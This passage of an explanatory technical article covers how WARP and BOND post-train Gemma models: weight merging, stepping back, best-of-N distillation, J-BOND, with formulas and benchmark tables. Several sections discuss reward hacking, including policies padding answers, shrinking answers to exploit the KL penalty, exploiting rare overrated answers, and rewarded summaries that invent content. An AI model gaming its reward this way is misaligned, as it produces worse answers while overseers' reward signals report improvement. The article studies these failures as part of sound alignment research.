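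The anchor can also be a fixed average of weights. In *SALSA* (also presented as *Model Soup for Better RLHF*), Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2024) trained two SFT models with different random seeds and averaged their weights to make the anchor. Before any reinforcement learning, the reward model already scored this average higher than either SFT model. With this anchor they could cut the KL weight from 0.2 to 0.01, a setting at which ordinary training produced gibberish. Across three models and three test sets, GPT-4-Turbo preferred the resulting policies to those from ordinary training in 50.7% to 57.2% of comparisons, with ties counted as half. The 57.2% figure comes from only 160 comparisons, 109 of them ties. Penalising distance from the two SFT models separately did no better than ordinary training, so the gain seems to come from averaging the weights.

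Zhang and Ba tested a moving anchor on a very different task, training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine. Accuracy over seven sets of questions was 5.9% before training, 31.2% after GRPO with a fixed anchor, and 34.8% with a moving anchor. But when they applied the KL penalty as WARP does, accuracy reached only 10.6%.

The problem was how the penalty is applied to each token. WARP subtracts a single penalty for the whole answer from the reward, which also penalises early tokens for differences between the policy and the anchor at later tokens. This adds a lot of noise in a long chain of reasoning and searches. Zhang and Ba's own version penalises each token only for the difference at that token. WARP's version follows the written objective more faithfully, but it did much worse here. The test covers only WARP's anchor, not its merging steps, and its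 rewards came from known answers. The result is still a reason to doubt that Google could have used WARP's penalty unchanged for Gemma 4's thinking mode.

### Merging the runs

The M policies in a round differ only in the order in which they see the prompts. To merge them, Ramé and colleagues work with the changes that training made, which researchers call task vectors. If θ₁ and θ₂ are two trained policies, their changes are δ₁ = θ₁ − θ_init and δ₂ = θ₂ − θ_init. Ordinary linear interpolation gives θ_init + (1 − λ) · δ₁ + λ · δ₂. Spherical interpolation gives

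θ_slerp = θ_init + ( sin[(1 − λ)Ω] / sin Ω ) · δ₁ + ( sin[λΩ] / sin Ω ) · δ₂

where Ω is the angle between the two changes and λ is 0.5 for an equal merge. WARP computes this separately for each of the model's 28 layers.

The angle turns out to be close to 90°. Take two perpendicular changes of length 1, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their linear average is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71. In the spherical formula both coefficients are sin 45° / sin 90° ≈ 0.71, and the result, (0.71, 0.71), has length 1. Linear averaging thus drags the merged policy back towards its starting point, and drags it further as the angle widens:

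| Angle between the changes | Length after linear merge | Length after spherical merge | Share of each change kept by spherical merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40° | 0.94 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 80° | 0.77 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 90° | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |

Earlier researchers typically found angles between 40° and 80° in supervised fine-tuning. Ramé and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning gives wider angles because each policy learns from its own answers, while in supervised training all the copies imitate the same text. The angle between the full weights, which include those of the starting model, is close to zero, so spherical interpolation of the full weights behaves like linear interpolation.

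In the experiments, the equal-weight spherical merge of two policies earned more reward than either policy, at a slightly higher KL. The linear merge had less effect on reward and mainly lowered the KL. With equal weights, both formulas give multiples of δ₁ + δ₂, so within each layer the two merges lie in the same direction and differ only in length. When Ramé and colleagues scaled the linear merge beyond its normal length, it did about as well as the spherical merge at low KL but worse at high KL.

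The length affects what the merge keeps. If both runs made the same small movement along some direction, perhaps towards clearer explanations, the linear merge keeps that movement at its original size, while a spherical merge at 90° enlarges it by a factor of 1.41. The spherical merge shrinks a movement that only one run made to 71% of its size. This could explain how a merged policy gets a higher reward than the policies it came from, since it goes further in the direction they share. The merge would equally enlarge a shared habit of padding answers if the reward model rewards padding.

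To merge more than two policies, WARP merges two, then merges the others into the result one at a time. Each new policy gets a λ of 1/M, where M is the number of policies merged so far, including the new one. With three perpendicular unit changes, the first two end up with coefficients of 0.61 and the third with 0.5, so the order matters. Ramé and colleagues call the scheme "certainly" suboptimal but found little variation over five repetitions. The front improved as they merged more policies, up to the five they tried. Averaging four checkpoints from the last third of a single run brought no improvement, so the runs need to be independent.

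Merging policies after reinforcement learning predates WARP by a year. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) trained one policy for each of several rewards and interpolated the weights linearly, so that a developer could choose the balance between rewards after training, such as completeness against factual accuracy in a summary. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and two rewards, interpolating between two runs gave nearly the same trade-off front as a series of runs trained on different mixtures of the rewards. Measured by the area between the front and an ideal point, where lower is better, the interpolated policies did slightly worse on news (0.367 against 0.340) and slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186). WARP, in its standard form, uses the same reward for every run and merges the policies to increase that reward.

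*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports a similar result in programming. In a series of policies trained against checkers of different strictness, some produced more wrong answers, and others produced more programs that exceeded their time or memory limits. Interpolating between two of the policies recovered the trade-off of the whole series.

### Stepping back towards the start

The merged policy has a high reward and a high KL. WARP then moves it back towards the model that began the round:

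θ_η = (1 − η) · θ_init + η · θ_slerp

At η = 0.5, every weight keeps half of its change, so a weight that training raised from 0.20 to 0.26 goes back to 0.23. At η = 0.3, the value Ramé and colleagues usually choose, the same weight goes back to 0.218.

This helps only if the KL falls faster than the reward. Ramé and colleagues prove that it does under two assumptions. The first is that the model behaves almost linearly between the two sets of weights, so mixing the weights acts like mixing the two models' predictions. Because KL is convex, the halfway model then has at most half the merged policy's KL. The second assumption, based on their measurements, is that reward is concave along the path, so the halfway model keeps at least half the gain in reward. Together, these assumptions put the front above the straight line between the two models.

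Beating the straight line is weak evidence, since an ordinary training run can do it too. The measurements are more persuasive. As η increased, KL grew almost in proportion, while reward rose quickly at first and then flattened, and the front lay above the curves of the two merged training runs. When Ramé and colleagues interpolated back toward the initialization from a single policy instead of a merged one, the gain was much smaller. Longer runs improved the front even at low KL, because the engineer could train further and then choose a smaller η.

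Some separate evidence suggests that pulling weights back can do more than a KL penalty. *Slow-Fast Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a method that makes several quick updates, moves the weights part of the way back and then continues. In tests on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learning mathematics, with three quick updates at a time, the average score after 200 training steps was 45.4 when the weights were pulled back and 40.6 when a KL penalty was used instead. With seven quick updates, pulling the weights back raised the score to 46.1, while training with the penalty collapsed after step 80. This method pulls the weights back every few updates, whereas WARP does so after thousands.

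In WARP, the stepped-back model also becomes the starting point of the next round, which uses fresh copies and fresh anchors. Each round therefore adds three tenths of its merged change to the starting model. If every merged change had length 1 and pointed the same way, the fifth round would start 1.2 units from the SFT model and its merged policy would end 2.2 units away. If the changes were all perpendicular to each other, the distances would be 0.6 and 1.17. Drift accumulates in either case, and in the experiments each round reached a higher KL and a higher reward than the one before.

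Ramé and colleagues compare η to a learning rate for the outer loop. Starting the second round from η = 0.3 gave better results below a KL of about 65, while starting from 0.5 gave better results at higher KL. A smaller η therefore suits a team that can run more rounds. Moving back towards the SFT model instead of the round's own starting point gave a similar trade-off between reward and KL.

### What it did for Gemma 7B

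In the main experiment, Ramé and colleagues ran five rounds with two policies each. The runs lasted 9,000 steps in the first round, 7,000 in each of the next two, and 5,000 in each of the last two, with 128 answers per step. Each round improved the front, but the gains shrank after the first few.

Those fronts measure reward with the same reward model that trained the policies. It was the largest one available to the team, so they had no stronger model to act as an independent check, as they had in the WARM experiments. They acknowledge that it reflects human preferences accurately only near the SFT model. For outside evidence, they compared the policies' answers with those of Mistral and Mixtral, open-weight models from the French company Mistral. Each comparison scored 1.5 points for "much better", 1 for "better", 0.5 for "slightly better" and 0 for a tie, with minus signs when the other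 model won:

| Policy | Against Mixtral 8x7B | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mistral 7B v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.0 | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 7B 1.1 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| One run with a moving anchor | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| WARP, round 2 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| WARP, round 4 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
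| WARP, round 5 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

The single run with a moving anchor did about as well as Gemma 1.1, which Google trained with BOND, another method with a moving anchor. The first full round of WARP added 0.05 to 0.07 points, and two more rounds added at most another 0.05. After that the scores stopped rising, although the reward kept increasing. The best result against Mixtral was 0.18, a little over a third of the way from a tie to "slightly better". That is respectable against a larger model, but the advantage per answer is small.

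On standard tests, the policy from round three beat Gemma 1.1 throughout:

| Test | Gemma 7B 1.1 | WARP, round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 55.6 | 66.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 25.6 | 31.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 53.1 | 58.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 56.4 | 57.6 |

The 11-point gain on GSM8K is large, and the table as a whole shows no sign that WARP damaged the abilities from pre-training. It is unclear how much of the gain came from averaging, because Gemma 1.1 was a separate product with its own training run, and the table has no row for a single run with the same reward model and prompts. The comparison with Mistral's models does have such a row, and merging gave a modest gain there.

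### Paying for several runs

The five rounds took 66,000 training steps, more than seven times as many as one run of 9,000. Stopping after the third round, when the model's results against other models peaked, would have taken 46,000 steps, about five times as many as the single run. The two runs in each round can proceed in parallel without exchanging data, so with enough hardware the three rounds take only as long as 23,000 steps. A moving anchor requires no extra memory, because ordinary training with a KL penalty also stores an anchor. The finished model is no slower to use than any other of its size.

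Ramé and colleagues call the extra computation that WARP requires "a feature rather than a bug". They see WARP as a way to turn more computation into a better model after pre-training, as developers have long known how to do during pre-training. Their argument would be stronger with a fairer comparison. The single runs they compared stopped at 9,000 steps, and a team with five times the budget could also spend it on one longer run, a search for better settings or more preference labels. Their results show that merging independent runs beats averaging checkpoints from one run, but not that it is the best use of the budget.

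Google can probably afford the separate runs at Gemma's model sizes. The runs could also serve different purposes, with one team training for safety and another for mathematics.

### Low drift does not rule out hacking

WARP improves reward at a given KL, but that doesn't necessarily mean less reward hacking, because KL is only loosely related to how much a policy exploits the reward model.

Ramé and colleagues treat KL mainly as a measure of forgetting, and the evidence for this is better, though mixed. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports the stronger result, that in a small image task a single curve linked KL from the base model to forgetting, whether the model had learned by reinforcement or by imitation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting across several language models, methods and datasets, and in some cases a larger KL went with less forgetting.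 It also measured KL in the opposite direction from WARP, averaging over the original model's answers instead of the trained policy's. In Ramé and colleagues' own measurements, KL closely tracked a loss of variety among answers to the same prompt.

A policy can have a high KL without hacking the reward model, or hack it while keeping KL low. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can have a KL near zero and an enormous reward while being no better than the model it started from. This requires the reward model's errors to be heavy-tailed, which means that extreme overestimates are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose the starting model would write a certain bad answer once in a billion attempts, and the reward model mistakenly gives that answer 1,000 points. A policy that writes it 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, gains about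 10 points of average reward at a KL of only 0.15.

Real reward models may not contain such answers. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token strings that the larger one would score too highly. Using the best string 1% of the time would have raised the reward by about 0.02 points at a KL of 13, too small a gain to justify the divergence. They prove that a KL penalty leads to good results when errors are light-tailed and independent of real quality, but they doubt that this independence holds in practice. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) also argues that a policy can have a high measured reward and a low real one at only a moderate KL.

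A policy with a high KL can still be good. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model trained to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers. A policy trained against it with no KL penalty ended far from its starting point and still did well in comparisons with human answers. Policies with equal KL can also differ in quality if they come from different procedures. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N sampling does, and merging is a different procedure from both.

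A policy can even exploit the KL penalty by shortening its answers. When Chegini and colleagues set a high KL weight with their averaged anchor, answer length fell towards zero, because an empty answer has no tokens on which the policy and anchor can differ.

Longer answers were a milder fault that KL did not capture in WARP's experiments. Length increased with KL, and at the same KL, policies from the third round wrote longer answers than those from the first. Ramé and colleagues regard this as a form of reward hacking, so some of the third round's extra reward at a given KL may have come from length.

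They dealt with it by subtracting 0.0005 points from the reward for each unit of length, presumably a token. At that rate, an extra 320 tokens would cancel the 0.16-point difference between the two fixed-anchor runs with different penalties. The length penalty worked because the team already knew which fault to look for, and a policy trained with it wrote much shorter answers. Merging that policy with one trained without the length penalty also reduced length, and gave a better front than merging two policies trained with the same reward, probably because the two had learned more varied things.

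## How does BOND train a model to match its own best samples?

BOND, short for Best-of-N Distillation, trains a policy to produce in one attempt what it would otherwise produce by writing N answers and keeping the best. This gives each training run a target, which WARP doesn't specify because it only covers how to average policies. Sessa and colleagues published BOND in July 2024, a month after WARP.

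### Picking the best of several answers

Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model to pick the best of N responses and requires no training of the policy. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that developers can therefore switch to a new reward model immediately, whereas with reinforcement learning they have to retrain the policy.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which best-of-n sampling gave a better balance between win rate and KL divergence than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty did.

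Best-of-N sampling takes a lot of compute. With N at 16, the model writes sixteen answers for every one the user reads. This is especially awkward for open-weight models such as Gemma, which people run on their own hardware. Those users would also need a copy of the reward model, which for Gemma 2 was about ten times the size of the policy. BOND moves the extra computation into training, where Google does it once.

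### How selection changes the odds

To imitate best-of-N, a policy needs to know how likely each answer is to win. Take one prompt and rank all the answers the starting model might give, from the lowest reward to the highest. An answer's quantile p is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than it does. The best of N answers has a quantile of p or less only if all N answers do, which happens with probability pᴺ. If the model rarely writes the same answer twice, p is practically continuous, and differentiating pᴺ gives the factor by which best-of-N multiplies an answer's probability:

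π_BoN(y) = π_ref(y) · N · pᴺ⁻¹

Here π_ref is the starting model and π_BoN is the distribution of the winning answers. When N is 4, an answer at the median is half as likely under π_BoN as under π_ref, one at the 90th percentile is 2.9 times as likely, and one at the 10th percentile is only 0.004 times as likely.

The KL divergence from the starting model is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning answers. That average is log N + (N − 1) · E[log p], and E[log p] is −1/N for the best of N, so

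KL( π_BoN ‖ π_ref ) = log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 4 this is 0.64 nats. The table gives values for other N, along with the chance, N/(N + 1), that the winning answer outscores a single answer from the starting model.

| N | KL (nats) | Win rate | Factor at the median | Factor at the 90th percentile | Factor at the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 0.5 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
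| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 0.0005 | 3.3 | 13.8 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% | Almost 0 | 0.08 | 34.0 |

At N = 64 even an answer at the 90th percentile becomes rarer, because one of the other 63 will nearly always beat it.

Researchers often used the KL formula as if it were exact. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound, and that the win rate can't exceed N/(N + 1) either. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-N gives the bad one with probability 1/2ᴺ, so the KL can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. For a discrete set of answers, the exact probability is

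π_BoN(y) = p≤(y)ᴺ − p<(y)ᴺ

where p≤ is the share of answers that score no higher than y and p< is the share that score strictly lower. The simple formula is accurate when every answer is so unlikely that N draws would hardly ever contain a repeat. That is a reasonable assumption for a paragraph about stale bread but a poor one for a yes-or-no question.

### A reward based on rank

The best-of-N distribution is the exact solution of a reinforcement-learning problem with a KL penalty. The best policy under that penalty is again proportional to π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ). If the reward is log p and the penalty weight β is 1/(N − 1), the exponential becomes pᴺ⁻¹, which is the best-of-N factor without its constant. Sessa and colleagues include a correction for repeated answers, but found that it made little difference and dropped it in practice.

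N therefore sets the strength of the KL penalty. N = 4 corresponds to a β of 1/3, and N = 16 to 1/15. As N grows, the penalty weakens and the policy concentrates on the answers with the highest reward.

Moving an answer from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises log p by 0.69, while moving it from the 98th to the 99th raises it by only 0.01. Training therefore mainly discourages bad answers and gives little extra reward for outstanding ones. The reward also depends only on the order of the scores. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that both properties make BOND more robust to reward hacking, but they don't test this.

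For the usual reward, best-of-N only approximates the best KL-regularised policy. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) describes earlier proofs that best-of-N approaches this policy under simplifying assumptions but needn't be close to it for a finite number of samples. Soft best-of-N gets closer by choosing among the N answers at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen. BOND starts from the ordinary version, which always picks the highest-scoring answer.

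### Why BOND mixes two divergences

Training has to bring the policy closer to the target distribution, π_BoN. KL divergence can measure the distance between the two in either direction, as in distillation from a larger teacher, and each direction leads to a different kind of training.

Forward KL, with π_BoN first, requires samples from best-of-N. The starting model writes N answers, the reward model picks the best, and the policy trains on it by supervised fine-tuning. Meta used this approach for Llama 2. Backward KL requires samples from the policy instead. The policy writes an answer, and the trainer compares it with several from the starting model to estimate the answer's quantile. The trainer then updates the policy by reinforcement learning, with the log-quantile as the reward and a β of 1/(N − 1).

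As in distillation, forward KL can spread the policy too widely and backward (or reverse) KL can narrow it too much, so BOND uses a weighted sum of the two, the Jeffreys divergence:

J(w) = (1 − w) · KL( π_BoN ‖ π ) + w · KL( π ‖ π_BoN )

Sessa and colleagues tested three values of w, the weight on the backward part, by training a T5 model to summarise news articles from the XSum dataset. Another T5 model provided the reward by checking whether the article supported the summary. They estimated each quantile from 16 sampled summaries and set N at 4, 8 and 16. Training with w at 0.5 reduced both divergences, whereas training on one direction alone left the other higher than the equal mixture did. The equal mixture also raised the average log quantile about as much as backward KL alone did, while forward KL alone raised it less.

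They repeated the comparison on the 7-billion-parameter Gemma with five values of w from 0 to 1. An equal mixture again gave the best balance between reward and KL, so the benefit was not limited to the small model or to summarization.

### Small N, repeated many times

N is difficult to choose in advance. A small N limits how far the policy can improve, while a large N eventually leads to overoptimisation, as in the experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. A large N also requires generating many answers to find each winner. It magnifies errors in the estimated quantiles too, because the formula raises each quantile to the power N − 1. If an answer's true quantile is 0.90 and the estimate is 0.95, the estimated factor is about 18% too high at N = 4 but thirty times too high at N = 64.

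Iterated BOND avoids these difficulties by repeating a small best-of-N. After one round, the share of answers at or below the original quantile p is pᴺ. A second round raises that share to the power N again:

( pᴺ )ᴺ = p^(N²)

Two rounds of best-of-4 are therefore equivalent to one round of best-of-16, and ten rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to best-of-1,024. These equivalences are approximate in practice because the policy never matches its target perfectly. In the ideal case, each further doubling of N adds slightly less than log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL divergence from the starting model, so the policy moves away from that model at a nearly constant rate.

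Sessa and colleagues run BOND iteratively using a separate anchor model, which begins as a copy of the starting model. The policy learns to match best-of-N samples from the anchor, and the current policy then replaces the anchor. On the news summaries, they updated the anchor every 1,000 steps, with N at 2 or 4, and compared the results with single rounds at N = 4, 8 and 16. The single rounds stopped improving, sooner at smaller N, while the iterated runs kept improving. Iteration let the policy improve further with fewer samples per prompt, but at any given KL from the starting model, the two approaches reached about the same quantile.

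Iteration removes the ceiling, so an engineer needs another way to decide when to stop. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) analyses what exact iterated best-of-N converges to. If each round starts from the previous round's result, the policy converges to an equilibrium that produces only the highest-reward answers. If each round also mixes in some of the original model, the policy converges to a compromise that stays closer to that model. Sessa and colleagues measure drift only from the moving anchor, so their method resembles the first case, and a long enough run would keep moving towards the answers the reward model scores highest.

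### J-BOND, step by step

J-BOND, the practical version behind Gemma 1.1, repeats best-of-2, which requires very few samples. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of prompts (128 in the Gemma experiments). For each prompt, the policy writes one answer and the anchor writes two.
2. The reward model scores all three.
3. For the forward part, raise the policy's probability of writing the better of the anchor's two answers.
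4. For the backward part, give the policy's own answer a reward of −log 16, or about −2.77, if it scores lower than both of the anchor's answers, and 0 otherwise. Subtract log( π/π_anchor ) for that answer, which penalises drift from the anchor. Then make the answer more or less likely depending on how the result compares with a baseline, such as the average for other answers in the batch.
5. If desired, add a further KL penalty that keeps the policy near the anchor.
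6. Update the policy with a weighted mixture of these parts, and move the anchor slightly towards the policy, as in WARP.

The reward in step 4 replaces log p because two samples are far too few to estimate a quantile. The estimate could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. An answer at quantile p scores lower than both anchor answers with probability (1 − p)², so its expected reward is −log 16 · (1 − p)². Sessa and colleagues chose the number 16 to make this equal to log p at the median. The match elsewhere is rough:

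| Quantile of the answer | Ideal reward, log p | Expected J-BOND reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −2.72 |
| 0.10 | −2.30 | −2.25 |
| 0.25 | −1.39 | −1.56 |
| 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.90 | −0.11 | −0.03 |

The simpler rule penalizes the worst answers less than the ideal reward would and barely distinguishes between good ones. Sessa and colleagues also tried giving an intermediate reward to answers that scored between the anchor's two, but saw no gain.

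With the pass-or-fail rewards that Google used for mathematics and code in Gemma 3, this rule penalizes a wrong answer only if both of the anchor's answers are right, assuming a strict comparison. That happens in 64% of cases if the anchor solves the problem 80% of the time, but in only 4% if it solves the problem 20% of the time. On hard problems, nearly all the learning would therefore have to come from step 3, which copies a correct anchor answer when there is one. Google's "improved" BOND may handle such rewards differently.

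### J-BOND against ordinary reinforcement learning

Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with REINFORCE on the 7-billion-parameter Gemma, using the same large reward model for both. They ran REINFORCE with a fixed anchor, two policy answers per prompt and a KL penalty of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1, and its final reward depended heavily on the penalty. J-BOND's reward rose throughout training while its KL grew at a steady rate, much as the theory of repeated rounds predicts. J-BOND also reached a higher reward at a given KL than any of the four REINFORCE runs.

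For an outside check, Sessa and colleagues had Gemini compare the policies' answers with those of Mistral's models, on the same scale as in the WARP experiments, where 0.5 means "slightly better". They also ran four standard tests, including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The figures are for the best checkpoint of each method:

| Test | REINFORCE | J-BOND |
|---|---|---|
| Against Mistral 7B v1 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
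| Against Mistral 7B v2 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Against Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| GPQA (science) | 26.6 | 31.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 45.4 | 54.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 26.8 | 28.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 53.3 | 54.1 |

J-BOND scored higher on every measure, and Sessa and colleagues call the improvement consistent and significant. The gain of nearly nine points on GSM8K supports that description. But the gains in the direct comparisons, which are closest to how people use an assistant, are 0.01 to 0.03 points and would be hard for a reader to notice.

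The moving anchor may account for much of the difference, since the REINFORCE runs didn't have one. In the WARP experiments, a single Gemma policy with a moving anchor did almost exactly as well as J-BOND against the same three opponents. The two projects may have used different prompts and reward models, so this is only suggestive. Comparing J-BOND against REINFORCE with the same moving anchor would settle the question, but nobody has published that comparison.

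In J-BOND, how the anchor moves affects the result. Sessa and colleagues replaced the anchor with the current policy every 50 steps instead of moving it 2% of the way there at every step. The reward rose at the same pace, but the policy drifted much further from its starting point. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, moving the anchor faster raised the reward sooner. Adding the optional penalty in step 5 to that model's training slowed the drift and improved the balance between reward and KL.

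J-BOND generates three answers per prompt, one more than the REINFORCE baseline but far fewer than the sixteen anchor samples in the first BOND experiments. This matters because generating answers is the slowest part of this kind of training.

### Other ways to distil best-of-N

Two other groups had the same idea at about the same time. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) derive the same target and call their method vBoN. It uses only backward KL and a single fixed N. Before training, the base model generates many answers to each prompt, which gives a much better estimate of the quantiles than J-BOND's two samples. Changing N afterwards requires no new samples, because N is only a setting in the formula.

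To test how many samples are enough, Amini and colleagues compared estimates from smaller numbers of samples with estimates from 600, using 5,000 prompts for film reviews. The two estimated distributions differed detectably on 6% of prompts with 5 samples, about 1% with 100, and none with 250. Policies trained with only 32 samples per prompt still did nearly as well as those trained with more.

They then trained a GPT-2 model to write positive reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward, and compared vBoN with three alternatives. PPO is a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. DPO learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. BoNBoN, which Gui and colleagues developed, trains on the best of N answers and also on the contrast between the best and the worst. The contrast has a precise target, which follows from the best-of-N formula. On average, the log of the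 factor π_BoN/π_ref should be higher for the best answer than for the worst by

(N − 1) · ( 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1) )

which is 5.5 for N = 4. BoNBoN therefore stops pushing the two answers apart once they reach the right distance.

Half of the points on the Pareto front came from vBoN:

| Method | Share of the front for win rate and KL | Share of the front for average reward and KL |
|---|---|---|
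| vBoN | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

Real best-of-N sampling still did better than all four. Plain fine-tuning on the winning answers, which minimizes only the forward KL, gave a poor trade-off and drifted too far from the starting model. This agrees with what Sessa and colleagues found on news summaries.

In a second experiment, Amini and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts and scored the summaries with a separate, larger reward model. With N at 100, vBoN clearly beat PPO at low sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, and the two were about equal at higher temperatures. The test used only one KL setting for PPO, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. BoNBoN and DPO kept up at low temperatures but fell sharply behind at high ones.

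Sessa and colleagues report that J-BOND beats vBoN on Gemma 7B, but the version of vBoN they tested used J-BOND's two-sample rule in place of vBoN's careful quantile estimates. They argue that those estimates would be impractical because they require sampling hundreds of answers to each of millions of prompts. The comparison therefore supports J-BOND's use of iteration and a mixed divergence, but it doesn't show how the original vBoN would perform.

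Yang and colleagues got less favourable results for J-BOND. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds, with 20,000 prompts per round, using either a variant of J-BOND or their own method, WIND. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores conversations out of ten, the J-BOND variant fell from 7.86 after the first round to 7.85 and then 7.78, while WIND rose from 7.99 to 8.06 and then 8.20. On school mathematics, J-BOND began and ended at 76.1%, and WIND reached 77.2%. Researchers seldom tune a rival method as carefully as their own, and J-BOND's decline is small. Still, the results suggest that further rounds don't guarantee better answers, even though in theory each round should produce answers that rank higher under the reward model.

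*Beyond Static Best-of-N* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, argues that computing the best-of-N target once from the original model limits how far training can go, and it re-estimates the target as the policy improves. J-BOND's moving anchor serves the same purpose. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes a different approach, in which developers keep using best-of-N sampling and train the model to produce good candidates for it. The model learns to mix its best answers with more varied ones, since choosing among N copies of the same answer has no benefit. Unlike BOND, which suits a model that must answer with one sample, this approach suits a company that can generate several samples per question.

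### What ranks protect against

Rescaling the scores does not affect BOND. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it might require retuning the KL penalty or the learning rate, and a few extreme scores can dominate an update.

A single round of Best-of-N protects strongly against outliers. In the earlier example, the starting model writes a bad answer once in a billion attempts, and the reward model scores it at 1,000 points. With a KL penalty of 0.1, the best policy under the usual objective would write almost nothing else, because the reward far outweighs the penalty. Best-of-N uses only the answer's rank, so it can multiply the answer's probability by at most N. With N at 4, the answer would turn up at most four times in a billion attempts.

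Iteration weakens this limit. Thirty ideal rounds of best-of-2 can multiply the probability of the top-ranked answer by up to 2³⁰, or more than a billion. A real run would probably never sample a one-in-a-billion answer and so couldn't learn it, but a moderately rare answer that the reward model overrates could become common.

Ranking also discards the size of the gap between two scores, which indicates the reward model's confidence. Two answers whose scores differ by 0.01 points are practically tied, but BOND treats that gap like any other difference in rank. When all the answers to a prompt are about equally good, BOND still trains the policy towards the ones that happen to score highest.

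Most importantly, using ranks can't correct a reward model that puts answers in the wrong order. Suppose that a tenth of the starting model's answers are padded and that the reward model places all of them above the concise ones. The share of padded answers rises to 34% after one round of best-of-4, 81% after two, and 99.9% after three. A bias of a hundredth of a point would have the same effect as a bias of ten points if it were enough to put the padded answers first.

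An example from Amini and colleagues shows how a reward model can rank a worse summary above a better one. A Reddit user worries that life with a boyfriend has become dull because they spend every evening on television series, Minecraft and board games. The starting model's summary was plain but accurate, and a separate reward model gave it 5.83. Best-of-N with the training reward model chose a summary that added sex, which the post doesn't mention, to the list of activities and broke off mid-sentence. The separate model gave that summary 7.14.

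## How do these methods work together from one training stage to the next?

Google DeepMind names the parts of Gemma 3's post-training but doesn't publish the order of the reinforcement-learning steps or the number of rounds. The pipeline below is therefore a reconstruction, with the parts in the order the method papers suggest and each link marked by how well it is supported.

| Stage | Basis for including it | Error it can introduce | Averaging applied | What averaging leaves behind |
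|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation from a larger teacher | Google states it | The teacher's mistakes and habits | None known | Not applicable |
| Preference comparisons | Google states that it used human feedback | Slips by single raters, and biases that many raters share | None | Not applicable |
| Reward models | Google states that it averaged them | Memorised labels and poor guesses about unfamiliar text | Weights of several reward models | Anything that all the models learned |
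| Policy training towards best-of-N | Google states that it built on BOND; pairing it with the averaged scorer is inferred | Wrong rankings turn into habits | Recent weights of the policy, used as a moving anchor (method papers) | Most errors, since the anchor slows drift without stopping it |
| Merging of policies | Google states that it built on WARP; merging BOND-trained policies is inferred | Quirks of single runs | Weights of several policies | Habits that the runs share |
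| Step back towards the start | WARP paper; use in Gemma is inferred | Loss of some real improvement | Merged weights and starting weights | A smaller dose of every change, good or bad |
| Further rounds | WARP paper; use in Gemma is inferred | Accumulated drift under an ageing reward model | None beyond the steps above | Not applicable |

The evidence is weakest for how WARM, WARP and BOND work together. The WARM and WARP papers both appeared before BOND, and their experiments used REINFORCE to train policies, so neither paper tests all three methods in combination.

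BOND uses only the order of the scores, so averaging reward models with WARM helps only where it changes which sample scores higher. WARM and WARP can also partly offset each other, because WARM keeps the reward model reliable further from the SFT model, while repeated rounds of WARP move the policy further from it. A team that combined them might get better answers, but its policy might be no further from the point where the reward model becomes unreliable.

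### An illustration: raters who like long answers

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how a bias could pass through these stages. Suppose that after distillation the model pads 20% of its answers with filler, but the padded answers are otherwise as good as the concise ones. When raters compare the two kinds, some pick the longer answer and the rest choose at random, so the padded answer wins 65% of the time.

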